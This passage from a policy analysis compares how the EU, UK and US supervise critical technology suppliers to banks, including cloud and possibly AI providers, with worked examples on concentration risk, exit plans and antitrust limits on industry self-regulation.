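The companies' lawyers have reason to be cautious about closer cooperation. The signatories agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", which the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

An agreement to develop models more slowly is more vulnerable to an antitrust challenge than an agreement to hire auditors, because it directly limits what customers can buy. Claiming that competition makes products unsafe may not be an adequate defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' professional society that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was unreasonable.

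Antitrust law is a serious obstacle, since a body strong enough to punish members that race ahead looks a lot like a cartel. Official encouragement offers only partial protection. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, helps lead the task force that the president created after the Accord, but private plaintiffs can sue without the agency's agreement. A law requiring every developer to meet the same standard would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing among themselves.

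Critics suspect that the companies' real aim is to avoid such a law. CNBC reports that they compare self-policing to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. President Trump praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing". The Accord suggests only that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". The chemical industry's history supports the critics' suspicion. King and Lenox note that its trade association began as a way to protect members from harmful regulation. They add that such a body can protect its members by changing public opinion instead of solving the problem.

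An industry's wish to avoid tougher rules doesn't determine whether its self-regulation works. Nuclear operators had reason to fear such rules after Three Mile Island, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) still inspected their plants. Fear of regulation may even keep an industry body enforcing its standards, as long as the threat lasts.

The Accord had not stopped lawmakers from regulating AI by late October 2026. Illinois had required safety audits, California had passed laws on approving AI auditors, and Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation. If Congress passed it, a company that already had capable evaluators could comply more quickly and cheaply than a rival that had delayed, so its caution would become an advantage.

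## Financial supervision of critical technology suppliers

An industry body can inspect its members, but the AI supplier that the five payroll firms share would not be a member. Banks have the same problem with the companies that run their computers. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts, and the banks' engineers couldn't repair Amazon's systems.

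Some governments therefore let financial regulators supervise such suppliers directly, as Britain does with its critical third parties.

### Why one bank cannot fix its supplier

Suppose 50 banks use the same supplier, which has a failure one year in ten that costs each bank £10 million. The supplier could halve that risk by spending £20 million a year on better testing. This would save the banks £25 million a year between them on average, but each would save only £500,000, so no bank would pay for the testing alone. If the other banks split the bill, a bank that refused to pay would still get the safer service.

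The supplier has little reason to pay either. If its contracts require it to refund each bank £500,000 in fees after a failure, the testing saves it only £1.25 million a year. A supervisor who could insist on the testing would make the country £5 million a year better off.

A bank also can't see the whole risk, because it may not know which cloud providers its rivals and payments processor use. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has monitored the financial sector's reliance on cloud companies since 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties* (2024). In 2021 the committee concluded that this reliance on a few suppliers could endanger financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly.

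A bank can still protect itself by keeping a backup that works when its supplier fails, as Ash did with its older payroll program. That would be expensive for a large bank that has moved most of its systems to the cloud.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, usually called DORA, has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies to withstand and recover from computer failures. It also lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets supervise the most important technology suppliers to those companies.

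The European Supervisory Authorities choose which suppliers to supervise by considering how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, how far those customers rely on it for critical work, and how hard it would be to replace. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they began with data from the registers of technology contracts that every financial firm has to keep.

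The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers, 19 in all, in November 2025. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* (2025) names Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* adds IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, so the list extends well beyond cloud providers.

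The lead overseer for each supplier is whichever of the three authorities regulates the customers with the largest combined assets. Under Article 35 of the act, the lead overseer can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and ask what the supplier did afterwards. It can also recommend changes, for example to how the supplier installs security fixes, uses subcontractors or avoids creating a single point of failure. The supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it won't.

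The overseer can't fine a supplier just for rejecting its advice. According to Legiscope, a compliance software company, the overseer can penalise suppliers that don't provide information, cooperate with inspections or report what they did about recommendations, but it must first wait at least 30 days. The daily penalty can be up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for no more than six months, so the total is less than two days' turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million in all.

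A supplier that rejects a recommendation faces pressure through its customers instead. The overseer can announce that the supplier's reasons were inadequate, and as a last resort national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. This threat is credible if banks could replace the supplier, but if most banks depend on it, cutting it off would cause the disruption that regulators want to prevent. That makes the threat as hard to believe as a promise never to bail out banks in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model.

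Distance also limits supervision. Financial firms may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation. When dealing with the subsidiary isn't enough, Article 36 lets the overseer inspect premises abroad, but only if the supplier consents and the host country does not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that regulators' control over cloud companies could still be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The Amazon fault of October 2025 illustrates the problem of distance, since it began in Virginia and reached banks in Britain.

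### Nine suppliers in the United Kingdom

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much the supplier's services matter to essential activities, and how many and what types of financial firms use them. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then supervise the supplier together.

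Their rules came into force on 1 January 2025 but applied to no company until 13 July 2026, when the Treasury's designation of companies belonging to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle took effect. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Treasury finding that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on those four for their infrastructure. Like the market shares of AI suppliers, this figure overstates how many organisations would fail at once, since a bank that used only Microsoft's cloud would have kept working through Amazon's outage.

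The Treasury announced five more critical third parties on 17 November 2026, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). BlackRock sells Aladdin, a system for managing investments, to other financial institutions. Bloomberg supplies market data, Bottomline and Form3 handle payments, and Broadridge processes securities trades.

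Suppliers on the list must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *‘Critical third parties’ face UK financial services regulation from 2025* adds that they may have to warn regulators about planned technology changes, staff shortages and incidents that are only just developing. Such warnings could help with a failure like the payroll supplier's faulty update, because a supervisor who knew about a large change in advance could ask how the supplier had tested it and whether every customer would get it on the same day.

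Regulators can also commission an outside expert to review a supplier, as they already do with banks. The rules require suppliers to prepare for customers leaving, so that a bank can recover its data and move its work elsewhere. Regulators can publicly criticise a supplier that breaks the rules, or restrict or ban its sales to financial firms. Like the EU's last resort, a ban would be hard to use against a supplier that most banks need.

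Supervision covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, so Amazon's online shop, for example, is outside it. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) also stresses that financial firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers, managing the risks and planning for failures. If supervision replaced those duties, a bank could drop its fallbacks and blame the regulators when a supplier failed.

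In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a sister company, and up to 1.9 million of them could not get into their accounts. In 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined TSB £48.65 million, partly for managing that supplier badly. Only about 80,000 of its 5.2 million customers, roughly 1.5%, switched to other banks in 2018, even though TSB had failed alone and other banks were still working. The fine and the cost of repairs probably punished the bank more than competition did.

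Such fines favour careful firms after a shared failure only if regulators judge each bank on its own preparations. British rules give regulators a basis for doing so, because since March 2025 large financial firms have had to show that they can restore each important service within a maximum time they set themselves, even in a severe disruption.

### The American approach

Under the US Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank hires another company to do work such as bookkeeping or posting deposits, federal regulators may examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator of the arrangement within 30 days. The Act has no list of critical suppliers. The power applies to any company doing such work, including a small vendor with one bank customer, though in practice regulators concentrate on companies that serve many banks.

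The examiners' reports go to banks that already have a contract with the supplier. A bank still choosing between suppliers can't read them, so the reports do little to steer business towards safer suppliers.

Credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members, are a gap in this system because their federal regulator lost its power to examine suppliers at the end of 2001. In late 2023 criminals attacked Ongoing Operations, a company that provided cloud services to credit unions, causing outages at about 60 of them. Examiners might have found the weakness, but examinations don't prevent every outage. Bank regulators examine FIS, which processes payments and deposits, yet a power failure there in January 2025 left many Capital One customers unable to use their accounts normally for days.

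The table compares the three systems.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers covered | 19 on the first list | Nine | Any company doing certain work for a bank |
| Supervisor | One lead overseer for each supplier | Three regulators jointly | Federal bank regulators |
| Standard | Recommendations | Binding rules | As if the bank did the work itself |
| Strongest sanction against a major supplier | Ordering banks to stop using it | Forbidding it to serve financial firms | Enforcement similar to that against a bank |

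### Whether the rules reach AI developers

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury replied in April that it was gathering evidence, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). After the first designations in July, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said that "there may come a time" when the government had to consider designating specific AI firms. Her comment, quoted in HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026), was milder than the committee's January recommendation, which had set a deadline.

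Neither the November group nor the first EU list included a company whose main business is developing AI models. So the Treasury had acted on the cloud part of the committee's recommendation but not the AI part.

Regulators still have some indirect reach over AI developers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell AI models through their clouds, including models from other companies. The Treasury names the supplier in its regulations, but the supplier learns from a separate letter which of its services count as material, so outsiders can't tell from the list whether these include selling AI models to banks. The rules also cover risks in a supplier's own supply chain, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026), so regulators could ask Amazon how it would cope if a developer's model failed. They have no such route to a developer that sells directly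 to banks.

There are reasons to wait before designating suppliers. The legal test concerns harm to the whole system, and financial firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey rated 62% of their AI uses as low in importance. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) quotes a letter in which the minister, Rachel Blake, said she expected to designate "only a small number" of suppliers.

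But the wait could be long. The first designations came eight years after the Bank's committee started watching cloud companies, and the Treasury expects each new recommendation to take about six months to process. The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, expects much of the critical infrastructure of financial services to run on AI by 2030. If AI suppliers took as long to designate as cloud companies did, their supervision would begin well after 2030.

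British supervision covers only the resilience of a supplier's services, such as whether they stay available and how fast they recover. An AI model could stay online but make the same mistake at every bank when it assesses whether people with irregular incomes can afford a loan. The supplier would then have no outage to report, and each bank would be responsible for noticing the mistake in its own lending. An American examiner might have more room to ask about the mistake, because the law treats the supplier's work as the bank's own, but it is unclear how far a law written for clerical services covers a general-purpose AI model.

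### Whether supervision makes joint failures rarer

The European and British systems are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent failures. The American system is old enough, but nobody can observe how the same banks would have fared without it. FIS's outage shows only that examination doesn't prevent every failure.

Supervisors have tested banks more than they have tested suppliers. In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover if a cyberattack got past their defences and damaged the databases of their main systems. It also required 28 of them to carry out an actual recovery test, and visited those banks. It concluded that the banks had plans but needed to improve them, partly by assessing their dependence on outside technology suppliers more carefully. The exercise was a good test of whether a single bank could recover, but not of whether one supplier could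 help dozens of banks at once. British rules come closer to testing this by requiring designated suppliers to rehearse their incident plans with a sample of their customers.

Suppose supervision halves the payroll supplier's failure rate, from one year in ten to one in twenty. If each failure shrinks every firm by the same proportion, delegating firms grow relative to careful ones as fast as before.

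If careful firms escape the shared failures, supervision that makes those failures rarer also makes caution less profitable. When delegating firms halve together in only one year in twenty, they grow by about 7.6% a year in the long run, up from 3.3% without supervision, and overtake the careful firms, which grow by 5%. For caution to break even, each of the rarer failures would have to shrink the delegating firms by 69% instead of half.

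Supervising suppliers is worthwhile because the public is better off with fewer failures. But firms may abandon their fallbacks as a supplier becomes more reliable, leaving fewer of them able to carry on when it eventually fails in a way its supervisors missed.

From 18 March 2027, British financial firms will have to report more about their incidents and suppliers, and regulators could use this information to help careful firms stand out. If regulators published how long each bank took to recover after a shared outage, customers could compare banks on something that depends largely on preparation. However, banks might become less frank, and criminals would learn which banks were weakest.

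### Designation as a seal of approval

A supplier on an official list may look safer than one that isn't. The Treasury anticipated this and wrote in its July letter that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services. The British rules also forbid suppliers from presenting designation as an endorsement.

It is harder to stop managers from drawing the conclusion themselves. A manager who would rather fail alongside his rivals than alone, like Keynes's "sound" banker, has a reason to choose the supervised supplier that most of them use over an equally good unsupervised one.

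The choice can also be sensible for each bank and bad for the system. Suppose ten banks use one supplier and ten use another, and each supplier independently has a serious failure one year in 20. All 20 banks are affected in the same year about once in 400 years. Supervision then makes the first supplier slightly safer, with a failure one year in 25, and the other ten banks move to it. Each bank is now a little less likely to be affected by a failure, but all 20 are affected together once in 25 years, 16 times as often as before.

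The EU's system is more open to this problem than Britain's, because a supplier that isn't on the list can apply to be on it. A company would volunteer to be inspected, and to pay the fees that fund inspections, only if it expected to gain something, most likely customers' trust. The suppliers Britain chose also welcomed designation. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* quotes a Google spokesperson saying that the framework could increase "understanding, transparency, and trust". This is weak evidence, since companies usually speak politely about a new regulator in an official press release.

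Several things count against the objection that designation acts as a seal of approval. The first four British designations went to the financial sector's largest cloud suppliers, so they followed concentration that already existed. Supervision also costs those suppliers money that smaller rivals don't have to spend. A seal of approval would probably do the most harm in newer markets such as AI models, where banks are still choosing suppliers and a few early designations could influence those choices. Nobody seems to have measured whether banks have moved towards designated suppliers.

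### When every exit plan leads to the same place

An exit plan sets out how a firm would stop using a supplier and move its work elsewhere. DORA requires financial firms to have tested exit plans for services that support critical work. British firms must also plan for leaving a supplier, and Mondaq (2026) advises them to check whether their exit arrangements are still adequate now that their suppliers are under supervision.

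Suppose ten banks use one cloud, and each needs 100 units of computing power. If that cloud fails, all ten plan to move to the same second cloud, which has 300 units to spare. Each bank rehearses the move on a different weekend, and every rehearsal succeeds. If the first cloud then closes for good, only three banks can move, even though a supervisor approved the other seven banks' plans. Magerramov had the same problem when he and his neighbours all switched to the same mobile network.

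A regulator who reads the plans one by one would not notice if ten banks were counting on alternative suppliers with capacity for only three. The EU authorities could notice by adding up the entries in the registers of contracts, because banks report on the standard form whether they have an exit plan and which alternative supplier they have identified.

Regulators could then ask banks to choose different alternatives or reserve capacity in advance. A bank that pays to reserve 100 units can move to the second cloud whatever its rivals do, and it might win some of their customers, as Nokia did after securing the spare chips. If regulators required all ten banks to reserve capacity, every bank would be safe, but the banks would have to pay for another 700 units at the second cloud that would sit idle in most years.

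Most shared outages are too short for an exit plan to help. Amazon repaired the October 2025 fault within a day, while moving a large bank's systems to another cloud can take months or years. Exit plans are more useful if a supplier goes bankrupt, raises its prices sharply or becomes steadily less reliable.

The technical work of switching AI models can be quicker, because many suppliers sell access in a similar way. But a bank would have to check the new model's work before relying on it, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. An exit plan that names a second model would therefore help in an outage but might do little about a flaw both models share.

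### Limits on concentration and second suppliers

Regulators limit how much a bank can lend to one borrower. In the EU the usual limit is a quarter of the bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mainly its shareholders' funds. DORA has no equivalent limit for technology suppliers. According to its preamble, rigid caps might hinder business and restrict firms' freedom to choose their contracts. Banks must consider whether a contract would leave them too dependent on one supplier. They may adopt a strategy of using several suppliers but don't have to.

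Limiting the share of computing that each bank can buy from one supplier would not necessarily reduce joint failures. If the limit were half, every bank might buy half from Amazon and half from Microsoft. An Amazon outage would then disrupt part of every bank.

A limit on each supplier's market share would do more. If no cloud could run more than 30% of the country's payments, an outage at one cloud would stop at most 30% of them, and customers could move to banks that were still working. The government would also have less reason to step in. But a regulator would have to decide which banks had to leave the best supplier, and competition would often punish banks for an unlucky choice of cloud as well as for carelessness.

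Another option is to require each bank to have a second supplier, which works only if either supplier can do the whole job. Suppose each of two clouds is down one day in 500. A bank that keeps its payments system on one and its customer records on the other needs both, so it is disrupted about one day in 250, twice as often as with a single cloud. If either cloud can run everything and a tenth of their outages have a shared cause, the bank loses service about one day in 4,900.

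Form3, one of the payment companies that the Treasury designated in November, already runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026). This costs more than using one cloud, and it doesn't protect against a fault in Form3's own software, which could stop payments on every cloud together. Banks that use Form3 to avoid depending on a single cloud depend on Form3 instead, which is why it is now under supervision as well.
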